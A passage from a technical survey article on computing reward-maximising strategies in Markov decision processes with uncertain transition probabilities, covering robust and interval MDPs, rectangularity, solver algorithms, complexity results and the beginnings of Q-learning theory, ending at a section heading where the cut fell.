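# Reward-Maximising Strategies in Partially Unknown Environments: Formal Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning

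## Markov decision processes and what an agent may not know about them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a random environment. At each step the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent also collects a reward. Richard Bellman introduced the model in the 1950s while developing dynamic programming, a way of solving a long decision problem by solving shorter ones first. Engineers and computer scientists now use MDPs to plan robot movements, schedule work and check network protocols.

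Solving an MDP means finding a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Researchers in formal synthesis, which grew out of the verification of computer systems, compute the rule from a model. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), which grew out of machine learning, find it from experience. The difference matters most when nobody knows the probabilities exactly, which is common. For example, an engineer may know that a robot's wheels sometimes slip but not how often. In *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access*, Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023) call the search for reward-maximising strategies in such partially unknown environments a central task of control theory, artificial intelligence and formal methods.

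### States, strategies and values

An MDP has a finite set of states, one of them the start state, and a finite set of actions. Its transition function P gives the probability P(s,a,s′) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For each state and available action, these probabilities sum to one. Its reward function R gives the reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s.

A strategy, called a policy in RL and a controller in control engineering, is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose actions at random. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, note that one fixed action per state is enough to maximise the probability of reaching a target, or the expected reward collected on the way there, while more complicated goals can require memory. Once the agent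 commits to a strategy, no choices remain and every event has a definite probability. The value of the strategy from a given state is then the reward it earns on average from that state, or its probability of success.

Three goals recur in the literature.

Total reward until a goal is the sum of the rewards an agent collects until it enters a goal state. This sum may not converge if the agent never reaches the goal. Baier and colleagues therefore consider only MDPs in which every strategy reaches the goal with probability one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead assign an infinite value to any state from which some strategy might never reach the goal.

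Discounted reward stays finite even over an endless run, because it multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. Discounting also makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step.

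Reachability drops rewards altogether. The value is the probability of ever entering a goal state, with no time limit.

These goals can favour different actions in the same model. Suppose a robot is one cell away from its goal. Going east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, as with one of the moves in an example grid that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use. An invented shortcut reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops the robot into a pit for good. For reachability, the robot should keep going east, which eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, against 0.9 for the shortcut. For a discounted reward of 1 on arrival, the shortcut is better when γ = 0.8, at 0.9 against 0.88, but going east is better when γ = 0.9, at 0.94 against 0.9. If the aim is to keep the average number of steps low, going east is better because it takes about 1.7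 steps, while the shortcut has no finite average, since the robot sometimes never arrives.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Bellman observed that the best value of a state follows from the best values of the states that come next. The agent picks the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and average future value. Each of the three goals has its own version of the equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′.

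| Goal | Bellman equation | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward until a goal | V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)] | 0 in goal states |
| Discounted reward | V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)] | none |
| Reachability | V(s) = max over a of [Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)] | 1 in goal states, 0 where no path leads to the goal |

V appears on both sides, so the equation does not give the answer directly. Value iteration starts with a guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. For the robot's reachability goal, the first guess is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the first round, going east scores 0.6 and the shortcut scores 0.9, so the robot's cell gets 0.9. In the second round, going east scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is now higher than the shortcut's score. The third round gives 0.984, and the value gets closer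 to 1 with each further round. The value after n rounds is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so the shortcut is better when the robot has one step left but worse when it has two.

A small change between rounds of value iteration does not show that the estimate is close to the true value. Suppose an action reaches the goal once in a million tries and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The true value is 1, but the first round raises the estimate from zero to only one millionth, and a program that stops there will report a value close to zero. Sound variants therefore compute a second series of numbers that approaches the value from above, and stop when the gap between the two is small enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) describe this scheme in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* and call value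 iteration the method of choice in most modern tools.

Finding the strategy takes one more step: in each state, choose an action that attains the maximum. (For reachability, ties need care. An action that stays put forever can tie with one that makes progress.)

Value iteration needs P, because it averages over all next states. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, gets by without it. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each real step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards what it has just observed:

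Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket contains the discounted Bellman equation with one sampled next state in place of the average over possible next states. Over many steps, the updates average over these samples.

### What synthesis and reinforcement learning receive and return

A synthesis algorithm takes a model and a formal statement of the goal, and returns a strategy with a proven value or a bound on it. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition, the statement may set a threshold, such as reaching the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, or require the best achievable value.

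An RL algorithm starts without a model of the environment, but it can try actions there and observe what follows. It returns a strategy, usually with estimated values. Some RL algorithms guarantee that the result is within a chosen error of the truth with at least a chosen probability. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and many RL algorithms lack it.

In RL, model-free methods such as Q-learning learn values or strategies directly from experience. Model-based methods first estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then compute a strategy from the estimates. Model-free methods can need many interactions, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out, which is a problem when each one takes time or costs money. But they don't use a model, so errors in one can't affect them.

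Model-based RL is hard to separate from synthesis. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) tries two criteria for separating RL from planning, the wider family of methods that compute actions from a model. The first is whether the algorithm can query any state or must continue from wherever its last action led. The second is whether it stores a solution for all states or only a temporary one for the states at hand. The criteria conflict for value iteration and for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because both use a model and store a solution for all states. Moerland and colleagues count both as model-based RL. By that definition, value iteration, the standard algorithm of formal synthesis, is also reinforcement learning, so the algorithm alone cannot separate the two fields.

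Baier and colleagues use RL for strategy synthesis. Their agent samples runs, turns the counts into an interval for each transition probability, performs value iteration on the resulting interval model, and uses the result to decide what to sample next. It returns strategies with lower and upper bounds on the value. The method thus combines sampling, as in learning, with solving a model with bounds, as in synthesis. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, see the same convergence in verification, where work has shifted from checking finished systems towards constructing controllers that are correct from the start.

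A bound is more useful if it accounts for errors in the model. A learner can replace each unknown probability with an observed frequency and solve the resulting model exactly, but the computed value is then correct for the estimated model and gives no guarantee about the environment. To get a bound that holds in the environment, the learner has to account for its uncertainty about the probabilities throughout the computation. For instance, it can plan against an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities it still considers possible.

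### Randomness, ignorance and data

A coin toss is random even for someone who knows the coin's bias. Someone who doesn't know the bias is also uncertain about that, but can reduce this uncertainty by tossing the coin. Philosophers and statisticians call the randomness aleatoric and the lack of knowledge epistemic. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a car. The same push on the accelerator produces slightly different speeds each time, and no realistic amount of measurement will remove that variation. But if an engineer knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, weighing it reduces the uncertainty.

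The transition probabilities of an MDP describe randomness, but not uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A Bayesian can represent that uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible models, but Badings and colleagues object that, without information on how likely each weight is, nothing justifies choosing one distribution over another. Even with a distribution, the attitude to risk matters. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown probabilities as random variables and work out which measures of risk still permit a solution by dynamic programming and which do not.

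Agents differ in how much they know about a Markov decision process. In a white box, the agent knows every transition probability. In a grey box, it knows the possible successors of each action, but not their probabilities. In a black box, it knows neither. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses a weaker kind of grey box, in which the agent knows only how many successors each action has. It can then sample an action until it has seen them all. After finitely many samples, some probability always remains unaccounted for, and a black-box agent has to allow that this remainder leads to certain failure or certain success. A grey-box agent gets tighter bounds on the probability of success because it need only consider the worst and best of the known successors.

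Work on black boxes usually assumes a known lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. If no transition is rarer than one in a hundred, an agent that has accounted for more than 99 per cent of an action's probability can conclude, with high confidence, that it has seen every successor. Whether it is more realistic to assume that the agent knows this limit or that it knows the possible successors depends on the application. Kueffner and colleagues report arguments that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, while an engineer dealing with component errors may know every way a part can fail but not how rare the rarest failure is.

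Agents also differ in how they can get data. With the most access, an agent can sample any action in any state, as in a simulator that can be started from any state. More often, it can only start runs from the start state and choose actions along the way, so it gets few samples from states that are hard to reach. With the least access, it has only a fixed data set that someone else collected. It can still compute correct bounds from this data, but they may be far apart, and it cannot gather more observations to tighten them.

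### Thirty steps in a row

Errors that look harmless in a single probability can become large in the value. Suppose an agent must complete thirty successful steps in a row, and each failure sends it back to the start. Each step succeeds with probability p. Write T(n) for the expected number of steps needed for n successes in a row. The agent first needs n − 1 successes and then tries once more, and with probability 1 − p this last try fails and the whole task begins again. So T(n) = T(n−1) + 1 + (1−p) T(n), which for thirty steps works out as

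T(30) = (1 − p^30) / ((1 − p) p^30).

The expected duration is about 73 steps for p = 0.95, 226 for p = 0.90 and 867 for p = 0.85, so an error of five percentage points in p changes it by a factor of three to four.

Such errors are easy to make. An agent whose true success rate is 0.90 will succeed in at least 95 of a hundred tries about 6 per cent of the time. If it then uses 0.95 as its estimate, it will predict 73 steps but need 226.

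The error can lead to a wrong decision as well as a wrong forecast. If there is also a safe detour that always takes 150 steps, an agent that believes the probability is 0.95 will choose the risky path, although at 0.90 the detour would save it 76 steps on average. More generally, Badings and colleagues note that optimal strategies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

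*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) includes a benchmark with a chain of 30 states, where the best action advances the agent with probability 0.95 and otherwise resets it. Another action advances with probability 0.5, and an agent that relied on it would need more than two billion steps on average to advance thirty times in a row. In the experiments, three of the four learning methods chose wrong actions for a while, most likely after poor estimates late in the chain. An agent that can only start from the beginning and always uses the 0.5 action reaches the thirtieth step in about one attempt in 537 million, whereas an agent with access to any state could sample that step at once.

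### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" can mean at least three things for a strategy learned from data, and they call for different remedies.

A strategy is robust to sampling error if it still performs acceptably when the agent has estimated the probabilities inaccurately from too few samples. More data helps, and so does planning for the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

A strategy may also have to keep working if the environment changes after learning. Old data is then harmful because it makes the agent confident in probabilities that no longer hold. Suilen and colleagues tested this by swapping the transition probabilities of their chain partway through, which made the opposite action best. They excluded the PAC-interval method from this test because its guarantee assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution.

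Robustness to wrong assumptions about structure concerns errors in the model's basic design, such as a missing transition. For example, an agent might toss a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance, however small, and 0 if the coin has no heads side. No finite run of tails can show which coin the agent has, so a model that wrongly omits the transition to heads can give a value of 0 when the true value is 1.

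The other structural error is a badly chosen state. A robot that identifies its position by camera may see the same door in several corridors, and each corridor may require a different turn. If the model treats all these places as one state, its transition frequencies average over the corridors, weighted by how often the robot visited each one while collecting data. More samples from the same routine will shrink the intervals around those averages, but the robot still won't be able to determine which way to turn.

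## Synthesis against a set of possible models, from 1973

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still compute a strategy with a guaranteed value if it knows a set that contains them. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treats this problem as a game in which the agent chooses a strategy and an imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities from the set. The opponent minimises the agent's discounted reward in the max-min version and maximises it in the max-max version. Satia and Lave solved both with variants of policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing the value of the current strategy and switching to better actions. They also considered a Bayesian version, which places a probability distribution over the possible models. In this version, the max-min and max-max strategies give lower and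 upper bounds on the reward, which an enumeration algorithm uses to search for the best strategy.

Later papers described the set in different ways. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) uses a finite list of linear inequalities for each state and action. These can express statistical confidence limits as well as verbal judgements such as "a jam is at most half as likely as a clear road". *Bounded-parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000) gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. This model is now usually called an interval MDP.

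The general theory dates from 2005, when Nilim and El Ghaoui extended dynamic programming to sets of models in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*. They did so because small errors in the probabilities can spoil an optimal strategy. Garud Iyengar independently did the same. An MDP with an uncertainty set in place of exact probabilities is now called a robust MDP, and the imaginary opponent is called "nature".

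### The robust Bellman equation

Let U(s,a) be the set of distributions over next states that the agent considers possible for action a in state s. The robust value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the inner minimum. For each action, nature picks the distribution that gives the lowest average future value, and the agent then picks the action with the best worst case. For discounted reward, a factor γ goes in front of the minimum. Robust value iteration is value iteration with this right-hand side. With discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the unique solution from any initial guess.

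Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives Satia and Lave's max-max version of the equation. Its solution is the optimistic value, which is the most the agent could earn under the most favourable of the possible models.

The extra computation comes from the inner problem, which the algorithm has to solve for every state and action in every round. The quantity to minimise is a sum of the values V(s′) weighted by p, so it is linear in p. When the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, standard optimisation methods usually solve the problem quickly. For intervals there is an even simpler method.

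### The worst case within intervals

Suppose an action has three possible next states, worth 0, 5 and 10. Their probabilities lie in [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.6]. The ordering algorithm finds the worst case as follows.

1. Sort the next states by value, lowest first.
2. Give each state its lower bound. This uses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 of the probability and leaves a budget of 0.5.
3. Spend the budget on the lowest-valued state until it reaches its upper bound. The state worth 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which costs 0.4.
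4. Move to the next state and continue until the budget runs out. The state worth 5 gets the last 0.1 and ends at 0.3. The state worth 10 stays at 0.2.

The worst-case value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5. For the best case, the algorithm sorts the states in the opposite order. The probability of the state worth 10 then rises to 0.6, the state worth 5 again gets 0.3, and the state worth 0 keeps 0.1, which gives a value of 7.5. If a second action were certain to lead to a state worth 4, the robust agent would choose it because 4 is more than 3.5, while an optimistic agent would choose the uncertain action.

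Interval MDPs limit the error in each probability separately. Another common choice, the L1 set, limits the total error. It contains every distribution whose absolute differences from a central estimate add up to at most d. Sorting the states by value again gives the worst case. Suilen and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds d/2 to the probability of the lowest-valued state and removes the same amount from the others, starting with the highest-valued one. If the central estimate for the same three states is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and d = 0.4, the worst distribution is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which lowers the expected value from 5 to 3.

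### What the robust value guarantees

If the true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set, a strategy that chooses a maximising action of the robust Bellman equation in every state earns at least V(s) on average from each state s. The agent does not have to find out which model in the set is the true one. No strategy can earn more on average than the optimistic value in any model in the set, so the best achievable value in the true environment lies between V(s) and the optimistic value.

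The guarantee concerns the average over many runs, so a single run can be worse. It also doesn't hold for models outside the set. If the true probabilities in the example were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the action would be worth only 3, even though only one probability would be outside its interval, by 0.1. The shortfall can be much larger over many steps. In the task of thirty successful steps in a row, an agent that believes each step succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 can guarantee that the task will take at most 226 steps on average. If the true probability is 0.85, the task will take 867 steps on average.

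A robust value is therefore guaranteed only if the set contains the true model. An engineer may take the set from a data sheet, or a learner may compute it from samples. In the learner's case, the guarantee holds only with the probability that the intervals are correct. Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the true model, but can lower the guaranteed value and never raise it.

### Rectangularity

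The robust Bellman equation takes the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is exact only if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that any possible distribution for one state and action can occur together with any possible distributions for the others. Interval MDPs and L1 sets have this property.

Under s-rectangularity, the weaker form of independence, the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but those in different states may not. For example, ice on a bend makes a car more likely to skid at any speed, and the probability of skidding at high speed might always be twice that at low speed. If the amount of ice is also the same on every bend, the probabilities in different states depend on each other too, and the set is not rectangular at all.

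Suilen and colleagues give a small example of how much such a link can matter. An agent chooses between actions a and b, and the two possible next states are worth 50 and 100. Action a leads to the state worth 50 with probability x, and action b leads to the state worth 100 with the same probability. The agent knows only that x lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

If nature sees the action before it chooses x, it sets x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b. Either way the agent gets 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature has to choose x without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin between a and b. Raising x lowers the reward from a by as much as it raises the reward from b, so the agent gets 75 whatever x is.

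The agent needs the coin because nature's choice can depend on the strategy, though not on the action drawn. An agent that always chose a would face x = 0.9 and again get 55. An optimal strategy under s-rectangularity may therefore have to choose actions at random, while under (s,a)-rectangularity one fixed action per state is enough. In the Bellman equation for s-rectangularity, the agent maximises over probability distributions on its actions, and nature then picks one joint set of probabilities for all the actions in that state.

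An analyst can always ignore the link and treat the set as (s,a)-rectangular. The result is still a valid lower bound, because the enlarged set contains the original one. In the example, the bound would be only 55, although 75 is achievable.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out in 2013 how the independence assumption affects how hard the problem is. The table follows Suilen and colleagues' summary of their results for discounted reward. The last column shows how hard it is to compute a given strategy's worst-case value. Polynomial means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows such a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems.

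| Uncertainty set | Independence | Strategies that suffice | Worst-case value of a given strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | Polynomial |
| Convex | s-rectangular | Random choice that depends on the state only | Polynomial |
| Convex | None | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex | (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | NP-hard |
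| Not convex | s-rectangular | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex | None | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |

Most algorithms therefore assume a convex, rectangular set. Models in which several states share an unknown parameter fall into the "None" rows and need other methods.

### Fixed and changing probabilities

A run may visit the same state many times, so it matters whether nature must make the same choice at every visit. With fixed (or static) uncertainty, nature chooses each distribution once, as when a robot's wheels slip with an unknown but constant probability. With changing (or dynamic) uncertainty, nature may choose a new distribution from the set at each visit, as when the slip probability varies because the floor is sometimes wet.

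Iyengar proved that, in (s,a)-rectangular models where the agent maximises reward, the robust value is the same whether the transition probabilities stay constant or change between visits to a state. The worst distribution for an action depends only on the values of the next states, which are the same at each visit, so changing the distribution cannot reduce the reward further. A strategy computed for a constant environment therefore keeps its guarantee if the probabilities change over time but stay within the set.

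The equivalence can fail when the goal depends on what has already happened. Suppose a robot must pass the same junction twice. A gust pushes it left with probability x and right otherwise, where x lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot must go left on the way out and right on the way back, and a wrong turn ends the mission. If x is fixed, the probability of success is x(1−x), which is at least 0.21. If x can change between the two passes, the worst case is 0.3 on the way out and 0.7 on the way back, which lowers the probability of success to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

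### Temporal-logic goals

Goals in formal synthesis often depend on the history. An engineer might require a robot to collect a parcel, then deliver it, and never enter a certain corridor. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Wolff, Topcu and Murray extended robust dynamic programming to temporal logic goals in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2012).

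The method translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that records progress. In the parcel example, its states could be "nothing collected", "parcel on board", "delivered" and "failed". A product model then pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. In the product, satisfying the requirement means reaching certain states, so robust value iteration can compute a strategy and a lower bound on its probability of success. In the original model, the strategy needs only enough memory to track the state of the automaton.

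The product contains several copies of each original state, one for each stage of progress. If the algorithm treats the copies as independent, nature can choose different probabilities before and after the parcel is on board. In the junction example, this lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.09. The lower bound is still valid for a fixed environment, but it can be too low. Suilen and colleagues expect assumptions like this one to affect optimal strategies for richer temporal-logic goals, but list the question as open.

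Puggelli and colleagues treated a different logic in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013). Formulas in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) set thresholds, such as "the probability of a collision is at most one in a thousand". Checking this formula for all strategies requires finding the highest collision probability that any strategy can produce in any model in the set. The agent and nature then both maximise the same probability, and linear programming can solve the problem.

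### Solvers with a reliable stopping rule

Like ordinary value iteration, robust value iteration can stop too early if it only checks for small changes between rounds. Both PRISM, a widely used tool for verifying probabilistic models, and the newer IntervalMDP.jl rely on this check, so neither can guarantee the precision of its results on interval MDPs. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents a method that computes lower and upper bounds together, so the user can stop it at any time and see the remaining error.

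The upper bounds can get stuck above the true value. Suppose an agent can either wait, for no reward, or leave, for a reward of 1, so the true value is 1. If the upper bound starts at 5, waiting appears to be worth 5 and leaving 1, so the bound stays at 5 in every round. The remedy is to find all groups of states in which the agent can stay forever without collecting reward, merge each group into one state and delete the actions that stay inside it. The agent can then only leave, and the upper bound falls to 1.

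Merging is safe if nature cannot influence which states the agent can reach. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore assume that all distributions in the same uncertainty set allow the same successors, which matches what the agent knows in a grey box. Without this assumption, nature can trap the agent in one part of a group by setting the probability of leaving that part to zero.

Such zeros can also make the value jump. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a state that leads to the goal with probability p, to a dead end with probability p², and otherwise back to itself. For any p above zero, the agent reaches the goal with probability p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 the agent never leaves, and the probability is 0. If nature chooses p to maximise this probability, it has no best choice, because any positive p can be made smaller. For sets described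 by linear inequalities, Meggendorfer and colleagues give a method that does not need the assumption when the agent maximises total reward. For some other goals, they may have to go through all combinations of possible successors, whose number grows exponentially.

The other problem is speed. A robust MDP is equivalent to a game on a larger graph, in which the agent chooses an action and nature then chooses a distribution. For sets described by linear inequalities, nature only needs to choose among the corner points of each set, since a linear function always takes its minimum at a corner. But a set defined by intervals can have exponentially many corners. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid building this game by solving the inner problem directly in each round, using sorting where possible.

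They compared their program with software by Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) that does build the game. On a 15 × 15 grid world, the new program took less than a second and the older one took 136 seconds. On a variant of the same grid, the new program took two seconds, while the older one had not finished after 15 minutes. Some of the difference is because the older program is written in Python and the new one in Java. The new program's speed was similar to PRISM's. For a network protocol with 46,878 states, the new program took 78 seconds and PRISM took 111. For one with 217,155 states, the new program took 88 seconds and PRISM took 40. Computing guaranteed bounds therefore took at most about twice as long in this comparison.

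### How hard exact solutions are

The robust value is easy to approximate when the discount factor and the desired precision are fixed. Computing it exactly is harder, and several questions about this were settled only in 2026.

For an ordinary discounted MDP, a linear program gives the exact answer in polynomial time. It has one unknown v(s) for each state and requires, for every action, that

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) v(s′).

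The smallest numbers that satisfy all these inequalities are the optimal values. In the robust version, v(s) only has to be at least the worst-case value of each action, so the inequality needs to hold for at least one distribution p in the set. This makes p unknown too, so the inequality now contains the product of two unknowns, p and v. Iyengar had already noted that the resulting problem is not convex.

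Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied sets described by linear inequalities, the usual format in practice. They asked how hard it is to decide whether some strategy has a robust value of at least a given threshold. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, they proved that a linear program can compute the worst-case value of any fixed strategy in polynomial time. The decision problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For s-rectangular sets, they proved only that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, which may still take exponential time.

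With a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration solves the (s,a)-rectangular problem exactly in polynomial time. Zhong and Ye (2026) give a short argument for why it needs so few rounds in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Each round reduces the distance to the optimal value by at least the factor γ. If the current strategy uses suboptimal actions, one of them falls furthest short of the optimum. After k more rounds, where k is large enough that γ^k < (1−γ)/2, the remaining distance is too small for any later strategy to use that action again. So every k rounds permanently eliminate at least one action. For γ = 0.9, k is 29. A model with 100 states and four actions in each has at most 300 suboptimal actions, so the algorithm stops after at most 8,700 rounds. For γ = 0.99, k is 528 and the limit rises to 158,400.

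The amount of computation in each round can still depend on how many digits the probabilities have. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions. In January 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sets that allow each probability to differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount, again with a fixed discount factor. In May, Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to L1 sets and proved hardness results for several other distance measures. In October, Zhong and Ye extended the result to all interval MDPs. For S states and A state-action pairs, their bound on the number of operations is proportional to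 (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS). The earlier results imply a bound with S⁶ log² S in place of S⁴.

Zhong and Ye also found an exact linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. It contains a copy of the variables for each round of policy iteration and constraints that make each copy follow from the previous one, rather than using the robust inequalities directly. Its size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor, and its solutions give the robust value and all optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

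Two obstacles remain. When the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs. Whether parity games have a polynomial algorithm has been an open question for decades, and Zhong and Ye still list it as one. For s-rectangular sets, they show that the robust value can be irrational even if every number in the model is rational, so no linear program with rational coefficients can produce it.

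### The charge of excessive caution

A robust MDP models nature as a hostile opponent, but most environments are not hostile. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so a strategy designed only for the worst wind may be needlessly cautious.

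Suppose the agent in the thirty-step task knows only that each step succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and it can again take the safe detour of 150 steps. In the worst case, the risky path takes 867 steps on average, so the robust agent takes the detour. This saves 717 steps if the true probability is 0.85, but adds 77 if it is 0.95, because the risky path would then take 73 on average. Whether the robust choice is sensible depends on how likely these cases are, which the uncertainty set does not specify.

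Rectangularity can make the robust value even more pessimistic. Suppose the agent has estimated the thirty probabilities separately, and each has a one in twenty chance of being as low as 0.85. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are that low is about one in 10^39, yet the robust value is calculated for exactly this case. But a single cause, such as a worn motor, could lower all thirty at once, which would make the worst case quite realistic.

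One response is to describe the set of possible models more accurately. Linking the two actions in Suilen and colleagues' example raised the guaranteed value from 55 to 75. But a link helps only if the worst cases cannot occur together. In the thirty-step task, giving all steps the same unknown probability does not change the guaranteed value, since 0.85 is the worst value for each step.

Another reply is to add information about likelihood. If weather records show how often each kind of wind occurs, the designer can look for a strategy that works on 99 per cent of days. This requires data or judgements that the plain robust approach does not need, and the guarantee no longer covers every model in the set.

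Abate and colleagues keep the full worst-case guarantee and choose better among the strategies that achieve it. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A strategy is best-effort if no other strictly dominates it. In their example, an agent waits in a state without reward and can try to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The first action succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and the agent gets no reward whatever it does, so all strategies are equally robust. But the second action is better for every other ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, its value is 6.2, against 4.5 for the first. Only the strategy that always takes the second action is best-effort.

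To find such strategies, the algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps every action that ties for the best worst case. It then runs optimistic value iteration on these actions alone. Together, the two steps amount to solving Satia and Lave's max-min problem and using their max-max problem to break ties. If only one strategy remains, it is best-effort, because any strategy that dominated it would have to match it in both the worst and the best case, and so would also have remained. If several remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their values rise as the probabilities move away from the worst case.

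Abate and colleagues tested this on grid worlds in which a robot can slip. The robot had two actions for each direction, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one whose probability could be lower but not higher. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM's strategy used the second action in 21 to 90 per cent of states, depending largely on which action the model file listed first. With the additional optimistic run, the strategy used it in every state. For a grid of 10,000 states, this run raised the computing time from about 50 seconds to about 55.

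The extra guarantee therefore takes little extra computation, but it only decides between strategies with the same worst case. A best-effort agent facing the thirty-step task still takes the detour, because its worst case is 150 steps rather than 867. It would do so even if the detour took 860 steps. As a next step, Abate and colleagues propose considering all strategies whose worst case is nearly optimal, so that an agent could accept a slightly weaker guarantee in exchange for a much better result in milder conditions.

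## Reinforcement learning with finite-sample guarantees, from 1989

Robust planning takes the uncertainty set as given. An agent that starts without one has to collect its own data, and in practice it matters how much it needs. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis without a bound on the amount of data required.

Each Q-learning update moves an estimate a fraction η of the way towards a target based on the latest step. With a reward of 1, a best next action worth 10 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so for η = 0.1 an estimate of 5 rises to 5.5. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and η shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/n at the n-th update of each estimate.

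*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) points out that convergence results like this one guarantee nothing after a finite amount of experience. Convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose a state has a single action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0. With η = 1/n, the n-th update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (1−γ)/n. For γ = 0.99, the estimate takes about 7 × 10^29 updates to fall to half its initial value. A constant η of 0.1 would halve it in about 700 updates, but in a random environment the estimates would never converge.

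### Counting the agent's mistakes

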